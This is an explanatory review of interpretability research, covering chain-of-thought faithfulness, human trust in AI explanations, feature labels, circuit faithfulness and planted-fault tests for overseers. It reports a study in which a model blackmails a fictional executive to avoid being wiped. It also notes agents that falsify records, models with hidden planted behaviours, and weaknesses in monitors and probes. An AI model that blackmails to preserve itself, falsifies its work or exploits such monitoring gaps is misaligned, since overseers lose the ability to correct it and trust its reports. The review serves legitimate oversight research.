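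Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a measure that handles close calls better. They removed earlier sentences and measured how much less likely the model became to write the original later sentence. In its simplest form,

influence = log P(later sentence | all earlier text) − log P(later sentence | earlier text with one sentence removed)

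where P is the probability that the model gives to the later sentence, and the researchers average over its words so that long sentences don't count for more. A deletion that only just tips the balance between two continuations gets a low score.

Wei and colleagues asked language models, rather than people, to rank the sentences in their own reasoning by influence on a later sentence. They then removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the later sentence became. On simple maths problems, the models' rankings scored only 40% to 54% as high as rankings based on influences the researchers had measured by removing sentences. The measured rankings had an advantage because the test used the same method. Even so, the result suggests that these dependencies are hard to see by reading the text, for models as well as people.

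An overseer usually cares more about the model's final decision than its next sentence. Deletion has another problem here, because the model may write the deleted idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore had the model repeatedly rewrite the rest of its reasoning until the idea stayed out, then checked whether the decision had changed.

One study used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The study looked at cases where the model blackmailed the executive. The model's reasoning sometimes included lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take to be the motive. But these sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

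Macar and colleagues warn that this result doesn't settle whether self-preservation influenced the models, since something inside a model could have an effect without appearing in the text. The result does show that the sentence that sounds most like a motive may have had little effect on the decision.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers can also overlook flaws in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one example of an AI judging whether something shown in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. A language model wrote the reasoning, and the researchers edited some of it to leave out an important step, contradict itself or include an invented detail.

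| Reasoning text | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, even though they were first asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When something was omitted, 39.4% reported an error, but some of them would probably have done so anyway, since 15.5% reported one when there was none. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in reasoning text from six models.

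These omissions left gaps in the argument that a careful reader could in principle notice. It should be even harder to notice that a model has left out an outside influence, such as the professor's hint, because the remaining argument may have no gap.

Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. They didn't change how much people agreed with the AI or trusted it. People may have missed more errors, or they may have been less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one.

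People who agreed with the AI's verdict also tended to trust it more and report fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. But spotting an error could also lead someone to reject the verdict.

The study did not test whether the written reasoning matched how a model had reached its verdict, so it measured whether people notice flaws in the text, not whether a faithful text would mislead them.

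### Judging answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how reasoning text affects whether people accept an answer. They chose hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited people who had finished high school, so that participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem.

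There were five groups of about 25 people. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, reasons why the answer was right, or reasons for and against the answer.

A different model wrote the reasons, without seeing how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. For one problem about an integral, the reasons for the answer explained a standard method, and the reasons against it listed mistakes that would have led to other options. Nobody tested whether any of the explanations were faithful.

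| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

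People who saw reasoning text accepted far more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The abstract says that reasoning text and one-sided reasons both make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness", but the figures for reasoning text don't support this.

The paper's other figures tell the same story. It also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong,

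wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For reasoning text this is 0.76 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% with no explanation, 58% with one-sided reasons and 47% with reasons for and against, all within about one percentage point of the table's figures.

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 41.9% with reasoning text and 47.3% with no explanation, so the reasoning text helped even on this measure. The results for one-sided reasons fit the abstract's claim better, since people who saw them accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. But the increase for wrong answers was about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

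The significance tests compare every group only with the one that saw reasons for and against, so they don't test whether reasoning text was better or worse than no explanation. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent suggests that a difference as large as the one for right answers would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Each person made several judgments, so this figure is only a guide.

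People who saw reasons both for and against an answer made more correct judgments than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw one-sided reasons (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, the estimated gain in correct judgments over no explanation ranges from −2.6 to +17 percentage points.

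Showing people reasons for and against an answer also didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted wrong answers, compared with showing them reasoning text or no explanation. People made correct judgments just as often with reasoning text as with reasons for and against. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

The table's last column is clearer evidence that people misread explanations. People were most likely to say that the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had made those reasons up afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the reasoning text, the only explanation that DeepSeek-R1 had produced while reaching its answer.

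Reasoning text may score badly partly because it is tiring to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations of it. A summary is easier to read, but the model that writes it can leave out something important.

### Why imperfect reasoning text is still useful

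Reasoning text can still help an overseer watch for dangerous behaviour, which doesn't require a complete account of how the model works. If the text contains a plan for blackmail, the overseer can step in without knowing which earlier sentence led to it.

A model's written reasoning also often affects its answer. In experiments described in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers changed numbers in a model's reasoning while it solved problems such as multiplying large numbers. The later steps and the final answer usually changed to match, just as changing a stored value in a computer program changes its later results. The exceptions were easy parts of the problem, where the model had learned shortcuts and didn't use what it had written.

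If editing a written step changes the answer, that doesn't prove the model originally used the step, since it may just be responding to the edited text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, also intervened inside the network. Their problems used invented names and took two to six steps, such as finding Blick's teacher and then that teacher's neighbour. They ran the model on a version in which one step led to a different name, and copied the model's internal activity at that name into the original run. If the model relied on the step, its final answer should change to the one the new name implied.

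In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, copying activity into the place where a step was written changed the answer for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% for copying it into a random place. Editing the written name changed the answer 88.2% of the time, so the usual text-editing test somewhat overstated how much the steps mattered. An even smaller model relied less on its written steps, and the share fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. These were artificial look-up tasks, but they show that a model can depend heavily on what it writes.

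Even text that omits an important influence can contain traces of it. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint, and gave it to the same model without the hint. The more of this reasoning they included, the more likely the model generally was to choose the hinted answer. The bias built up gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" often signals that the model is reconsidering, and it appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

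The researchers found something similar when a model decided whether to interview job applicants. They changed only the names on the CVs, to suggest applicants of different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning. Yet differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between how often the model chose to interview Black women and White men. The pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

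An auditor could use this method to look for unstated bias, but it took 500 reasoning texts for each version of a CV. A manager who reads a single assessment would probably see only ordinary comments about the applicant's experience.

Reasoning text may also become less reliable on problems unlike those a model was trained on. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used maths problems for which every written step could be checked. On the hardest ones, which were harder than the training problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The model may still have done useful work internally, and the experiment didn't test whether the text was faithful. But an overseer who had learned to rely on the text during easier tasks couldn't detect the change from the answers alone, because they were still correct.

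## Feature labels and circuits that match the model only in part

An overseer who can't rely on what a model writes can look at the activity inside the network instead. That activity is a long list of numbers, so researchers have to describe it in words before anyone can use it. They label features, or combine features and larger components into circuits. Either kind of explanation can fit the examples researchers used to build and test it but be wrong about the model on other examples.

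### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on many texts and collect the ones that activate the feature most. A person or a language model then looks for what those texts have in common. If the top ten all mention watermelons, the label will be "watermelon". This label describes the texts in one collection that activate the feature most, and it may not fit any others.

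Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested single neurons in BERT's last layer on sentences from four sources. Among questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, so "song titles" would have been a sensible label. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described a football club's stadium plans, the Battle of Britain and a record contract. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

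Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they produced the highest activation. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron in BERT, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Randomly chosen directions in BERT's activity looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their highest-activation sets. A convincing pattern is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a neuron for that concept.

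Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together and sentences from different sources in different regions. The ten most northerly people in France are probably neighbours with similar accents, as are the ten most northerly in Brazil, but we can't learn what "north" means from either accent. Similarly, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic, and the topic depends on the source.

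Some patterns did hold in more than one source. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more common, or less common, as the neuron's activity rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every label on several datasets.

### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature

Researchers now often label features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions usually match single concepts more closely than neurons do. But they are approximations of the model's activity rather than parts of the model, so they have their own faults.

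Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature becomes active on everything its examples would lead a reader to expect. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more of the same kind. Then

sensitivity = share of the new texts that activate the feature

They never showed the language model a label, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the score.

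Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2, a small open model. Of the features they tested, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well a label predicts a feature's activity. Yet 82 of these (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The problem may be more common in the whole dictionary, because they had already excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled.

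To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, human annotators compared them with the original examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Suppose an overseer uses a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm. Every text that activates it may be a harmful request, so the label looks right. But if the feature's sensitivity is 0.2, four out of five similar requests won't activate it. This can easily be missed when testing the label if harmful requests are rare, because most texts that don't activate the feature will be unrelated to harmful requests, and "inactive" is easy to predict for those.

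One known cause is feature absorption. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so when an "algebra" feature is active, a more general "maths" feature may stay off. A reader wouldn't expect from the label that the "maths" feature misses some algebra text. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, although they usually do better on label tests.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar trade-off for images. They made pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. For the features they had matched to "striped", they calculated

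response = (1 if any of them is active after the change, otherwise 0) − (the same before the change)

and averaged this over many pairs. If the features really stand for stripes, adding stripes should give a response near 1. Larger dictionaries matched human descriptions of the pictures better, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the described attribute changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

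### Predicting when a feature will be active

People can often predict a feature's activity in extreme cases. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new photos would also activate it. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing real photos and 82% after seeing synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much as possible. People who saw no examples did little better than guessing.

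Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the picture is faithful. Many researchers had expected the synthetic images to show more precisely what a unit responds to, but in one of the paper's examples, a unit responds to random noise, like the static on an old television, and the program's "ideal" image for it is a plain grey square.

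The photos in the test were among those that activated the unit most and least, so the experiment showed that people could tell extremes apart. A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took one photo that strongly activated a unit, made two copies with a square covering a different part of each, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. If people knew that the unit responded to dogs' eyes, for example, they should choose the copy with the eyes showing.

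Without examples, people were right about 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that the main object in the photo mattered. With examples, they were right 66% to 68% of the time, whether they saw photos, synthetic images or both. Blurring all but the most important part of each example photo didn't clearly help. The researchers had found all the examples by running the network, so the photos were an exact record of what activated the unit, but people still learned little from them about which part of a picture mattered.

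Recent tests with text have had better results. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a feature's label and chose which of two texts would activate the feature. The texts were similar in meaning, so the annotators couldn't succeed just by recognising the general topic. On average, they were right on 43.67 of 50 features with labels from the best method and 31.67 with labels from another method, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

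In *Explanations that Transfer* (November 2026), Bouchacourt and Brison tested feature descriptions with five medical experts. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on a search system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. For each of 30 features, the experts read a description and one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were activating passages rated as unlikely to activate the feature.

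This is good evidence that clinicians can use some feature descriptions. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, in a dictionary of probably about 3,000, so the experts' success is weak evidence about ordinary features. With only 30 passages, the true success rate for these top features could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. A single expert would probably do worse than the average of five.

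The automated results covered a wider range of features and were weaker. When a language model used the descriptions to predict feature activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual activity on the collection used for training, but only 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical collections. One would expect this drop from the BERT study.

Feature descriptions can also help explain a mistake. One query was about which laboratory tests newborn babies need while taking drugs called retinoids, and how often. The search system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. Features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage, which used those words repeatedly. Of the four features listed, only "infant health" favoured the right passage, and it was inactive on the wrong one. An engineer could learn from this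 that the system gave too little weight to the patients' age. But the four features made up only 53% of one passage's score and 35% of the other's, and nobody tested whether such explanations help engineers fix the system.

All of these experiments asked people to predict what a feature would do, not what the model would do. A label can be right even if the feature has little effect on the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason for studying circuits, since much of a model's behaviour comes from many components working together.

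### How researchers find and test a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a narrow behaviour and write many prompts that produce it. In one study, GPT-2 had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible year. Researchers also decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers or smaller components. They then replace the activity of one part at a time to see which replacements change the answer. In the GPT-2 study, early components responded to the "17", and later ones made years above 17 more likely.

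An automated method can do much of this work by removing each connection that hardly affects the model's output. The connections that remain form the circuit. Researchers then test the circuit by ablating everything else and calculating a faithfulness score such as F.

Researchers found the circuit for completing names in GPT-2 by hand. It contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. In the sentence "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", some heads detect that "Courtney" occurs twice. Others use this to steer a later group of heads away from the repeated name, and that group copies "Sara" to the output. People can easily follow the explanation that the model finds the repeated name and gives the other one.

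### Errors that the average hides

Zhang and colleagues report that this circuit has an F of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2's mistakes. They tested it on the sentence above and others like it, replacing the activity of the missing heads with average activity. GPT-2 chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, and the circuit agreed with it on 99.5% of the prompts it got right. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right name on the 84.8% of mistakes it didn't reproduce.

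If ε is the model's error rate, then

overall agreement = (1 − ε) × agreement on right answers + ε × agreement on errors

Here ε is 0.00884, so the errors can change the total by less than one percentage point.

| | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-built circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| A circuit equally good on both | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
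| A rule that always gives the right name | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

As the last row shows, a rule that always gives the right name would agree with GPT-2 slightly more often than the circuit does, and someone could write that rule without looking at GPT-2. High overall agreement on an easy task therefore mostly shows that the circuit can do the task.

A circuit that matches a model only in part can fail to explain the model's mistakes. Suppose GPT-2 outputs "Courtney" for the sentence about the hospital, and an engineer examines the circuit to find out why. The circuit outputs "Sara", so it can't explain the mistake. Worse, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the model compares the names and uses nothing else in the sentence.

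### Where the gap was smaller

Three automatically found circuits for the same task reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of GPT-2's errors under the same ablation, even though the methods that found them were designed to match GPT-2's outputs, right or wrong. The results varied more with other ablations and tasks. In one of the other tasks, a small model had to fill in the next argument name in code documentation, and it was wrong about 35% of the time.

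| Task and circuit | What replaced the rest of the network's activity | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, built by hand | Average activity | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names, built by hand | Activity from another sentence | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Names, best automated circuit | Average activity | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Code, built by hand | Average activity | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Code, built by hand | Activity from another example | 47.2% | 38.9% |
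| Code, automated | Average activity | 65.6% | 69.4% |

A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better circuit. Changing the ablation cut the hand-built code circuit's gap from 41 to 8 points, but mainly because the circuit matched far fewer right answers. The automated code circuit is a better example, since it reproduced most of the model's right answers and most of its wrong ones.

Part of the gap can also arise because models often make mistakes when two answers are almost equally likely, and then even a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. On hard science questions for Llama 3.1, one circuit matched 80% of right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the equally close right answers. So this circuit matched the model less often when the answers were close,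 even if the model was right. Closeness doesn't explain the gap for the names circuit, which matched 94.9% of the equally close right answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain this either. On the same science questions, another model, Gemma 2, was wrong on 38% of the examples that the researchers used to find its circuit. The circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

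### Repairing the circuit

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the names circuit. They added back omitted heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, and kept the additions that reproduced more of GPT-2's mistakes without losing many right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, and simply shifting the circuit's preference towards the repeated name reproduced 20%.

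The repaired circuit reproduced 137 of GPT-2's mistakes that the original circuit had missed. Many of them depended on the object in the sentence, such as the bone. When the experimenters gave the added heads information from the word "snack" instead of the original object, the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The simple account of the circuit, in which only the names count, had left out the object's effect, which often decided the answer when GPT-2 was wrong. The experiment doesn't show what about the object matters.

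The repaired circuit is harder for readers to understand, because the repair added 63 heads at particular positions to the original 26 and no one-sentence summary covers the result. The researchers also chose the additions for their effect on errors in one small model, so they can't say whether the approach would work elsewhere. They recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, and treating that agreement as a minimum requirement, because a circuit could reproduce every mistake and still work differently from the model.

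### Can an intervention create the mechanism it seems to find?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing one direction in a network's activity can change the answer as expected even when the model does not normally use that direction.

They explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. Three units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, lie between the input x and the output, and

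h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal seems to travel through h₃. The value of h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value of h₂ would affect the output, but it is always zero.

We now run the network on 1, but set its activity along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally to the value it has in a run on 5. h₁ and h₂ add up to 1 in the run on 1 and to 5 in the run on 5, so the intervention makes up the difference of 4 by adding 2 to each. The three units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the direction seems to carry the input. But h₂ is always zero in normal use, and h₃, which does carry the input, hasn't changed.

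Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2's handling of names. They took a block of the network that earlier work had found to contribute little and searched it for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. Changing that direction weakened GPT-2's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but replacing the activity of the whole block strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that, like h₁ in the tiny network, can't affect later layers, the 46.7% effect fell to 13.5%.

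They also searched the main channel that every layer reads from and adds to, and found a direction there that passed their checks. Changing it usually reversed GPT-2's preference, and removing the part of the direction with no later effect made little difference to this result. So they object to relying on the intervention alone, not to looking for such directions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that networks often spread information over many units and that directions like these are really part of how a network represents it. They also point out that the proposed check fails in the tiny network. It flags h₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues treat as the real carrier, because a change in h₂ can also cancel out part of that direction. An intervention meant to turn 1 into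 5 gives 1.8 when it uses only the remaining part.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Changing the supposedly illusory direction made the model switch names at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component is important if changing it removes nearly half of the model's preference for one name, even if that change rarely reverses the answer by itself.

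Both sides accept that the intervention changes the output, but they disagree about what that shows. I think the reply is right that the check can't reliably separate real mechanisms from false ones. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since describing the same units with different axes would swap the roles. But the reply doesn't remove the practical risk. Knowing that changing a direction changes the answer may be enough for someone who wants to control a model, but someone who wants to know how the model reached an answer in normal use needs more evidence. If replacing the whole component has no such effect, that should count against the proposed mechanism.

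### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Researchers also simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activity varies most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

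Researchers trained small language models to close brackets correctly, as in "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The researchers then simplified the activity that determines which parts of the input the model uses, reducing it to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original nearly every time, a fidelity close to 100%. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer.

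A reader of the simplified model would therefore have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which let the model attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, would have led a reader to overestimate the original. This version matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger on tasks that required exact rules than on tasks where nearby text gave several clues.

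These failures resemble those of stand-ins that rely on the wrong one of two correlated inputs. The simplification keeps what was enough for the familiar data but may discard something that matters in unfamiliar cases. Overseers often want to predict what the model will do in those cases.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the final output, usually as a diagram with arrows. The arrows are based on slopes, which estimate how much a small change in one feature would change the next. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied the effects of larger changes.

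In many sparse autoencoders, only a fixed number of features can be active at once, such as the 16 with the highest scores out of 32,768. If a researcher switches one feature off, the scores in the next layer shift, and a feature just below the cut-off may replace one just above it. A standard graph includes only the features that were originally active, so it can't show the replacement. In small open language models, switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change.

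Li corrected this by predicting the new scores and choosing the top features again. The typical error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li used the predicted features to estimate how the model's output would change on a subject-verb agreement task, the corrected graph did worse than the standard one. The features that entered or left the top set produced a larger change in the estimate than occurred in the model's output. The output test covered only one task and one small model, but it shows that a graph can describe the features more accurately and still predict the model's output less accurately.

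### Evidence from people who use circuits

A search of the research literature up to early December 2026 found no controlled experiment on whether circuits or attribution graphs improve people's judgements about a model, though researchers have run such experiments with importance scores, written reasons and visible formulas. Claims that circuits help an overseer therefore rest on tests of the circuits themselves and on researchers' own experience.

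*ADAG* (2026) points out that even after researchers have found and verified a circuit, much work remains to make it understandable to people. Its method groups related features and describes each group automatically. It reproduced an earlier human analysis of how a model works out state capitals, and it found groups of features behind a prompt that made Llama 3.1 give harmful medical advice. But faithfulness tests don't cover this step, and each grouping or description can lose information, so a faithfulness score for the original circuit doesn't necessarily apply to the diagram that a person reads.

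A few studies have involved small numbers of people. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five PhD students who already knew the technique tried a tool for browsing features, which shows how often the model is wrong when each feature is active. The study aimed to assess the tool's usability, not whether it led to better conclusions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility, not the faithfulness, of explanations for 40 features, and their pass-or-fail decisions agreed on 92.5% of them.

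In the closest evidence about prediction, Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools for describing a model's internal activity didn't improve another language model's predictions overall. People might do better or worse. Researchers could easily test this with the names circuit by showing some people the 26 heads and others only examples of GPT-2's answers, then asking both groups which name GPT-2 will choose on a set of prompts that includes some it gets wrong.

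## Testing whether interpretability helps an overseer

In most experiments so far, the model was wrong often enough for people to see several mistakes in one session, and the experimenters knew the right answers. An overseer usually has neither advantage. A serious fault might affect one model in a hundred or one conversation in a million. Someone who has read two hundred explanations and found no faults will probably read the next one less carefully.

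An overseer often can't check the answer an interpretability tool gives. Karvonen and colleagues describe a developer who wants to know whether a model behaved as it did because it recognised a test. If the model doesn't mention recognising it, there may be no clean experiment to settle the question, and a tool that reads the network's activity may provide the only evidence.

An overseer may also stop investigating too early because an explanation is reassuring. If the reassurance is mistaken, the error can stay hidden, whereas a false alarm is often discovered when the overseer investigates it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

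### How a planted-fault test works

Some faults are too rare to wait for, so researchers plant them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained a network to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added a hospital's tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to rely on the tag.

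The next step is to confirm that the network has the fault. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images that the network had put in other classes, and measured how often the network then switched its answer to the pre-puberty class. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue they tested.

Planted faults don't always pass such a check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 language models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour. Only seven passed, meaning that they showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An overseer who finds no hidden behaviour in one of the other six may be correct.

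The experimenters also need sound models, preferably with harmless oddities, because otherwise an overseer who flags everything gets a perfect score. They then randomly assign the overseers to three groups. All three get ordinary tests, but one also gets the interpretability tool and another also gets a placebo explanation. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a simpler design, in which the comparison group sees only the model's predictions. Neither that design nor any of the tests below includes a placebo group.

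The experimenters don't tell the overseers what the fault is. At the end, they compare how many faulty and sound models each group flagged and how confident it was. Confidence matters because a team that is 60% sure a model is safe will keep looking, while a team that is 95% sure may release it.

### Why false alarms matter when faults are rare

Let p be the share of models that are faulty. Overseers flag a share s of the faulty models and a share f of the sound ones. Then

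share of flagged models that are faulty = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden fault. Ordinary testing flags 50% of the faulty models and 2% of the sound ones. Adding an interpretability tool raises these rates to 80% and 10%.

| | Ordinary testing | With the tool as well |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Sound models flagged, out of 990 | 20 | 99 |
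| Share of flagged models that are faulty | 20% | 7.5% |
| Share of cleared models that are faulty | 0.5% | 0.2% |

If the overseers can investigate every flagged model thoroughly, the tool helps them find three more faults. But if they have time for only 25 investigations, they can investigate every model flagged by ordinary testing and find five faults. With the tool, they have to choose 25 of the 107 flagged models, and they will find only about two faults unless they know which models are the most suspicious. An experiment with only faulty models would have missed this problem, because it would have shown only that the tool flags 80% of them and ordinary testing flags 50%.

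Detectors that read a network's activity have the same trade-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, using records of AI agents that sometimes falsified things. The probe scored 0.979 on a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But when set to raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless turns, it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

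Even with a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, a harmless 50-turn run has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the false alarms are independent.

### Faulty image models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's breed predictions and heat maps. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

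Some models had learned from wrongly labelled pictures, and the experimenters had reset the top layer of another. People firmly rejected these models, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without a heat map.

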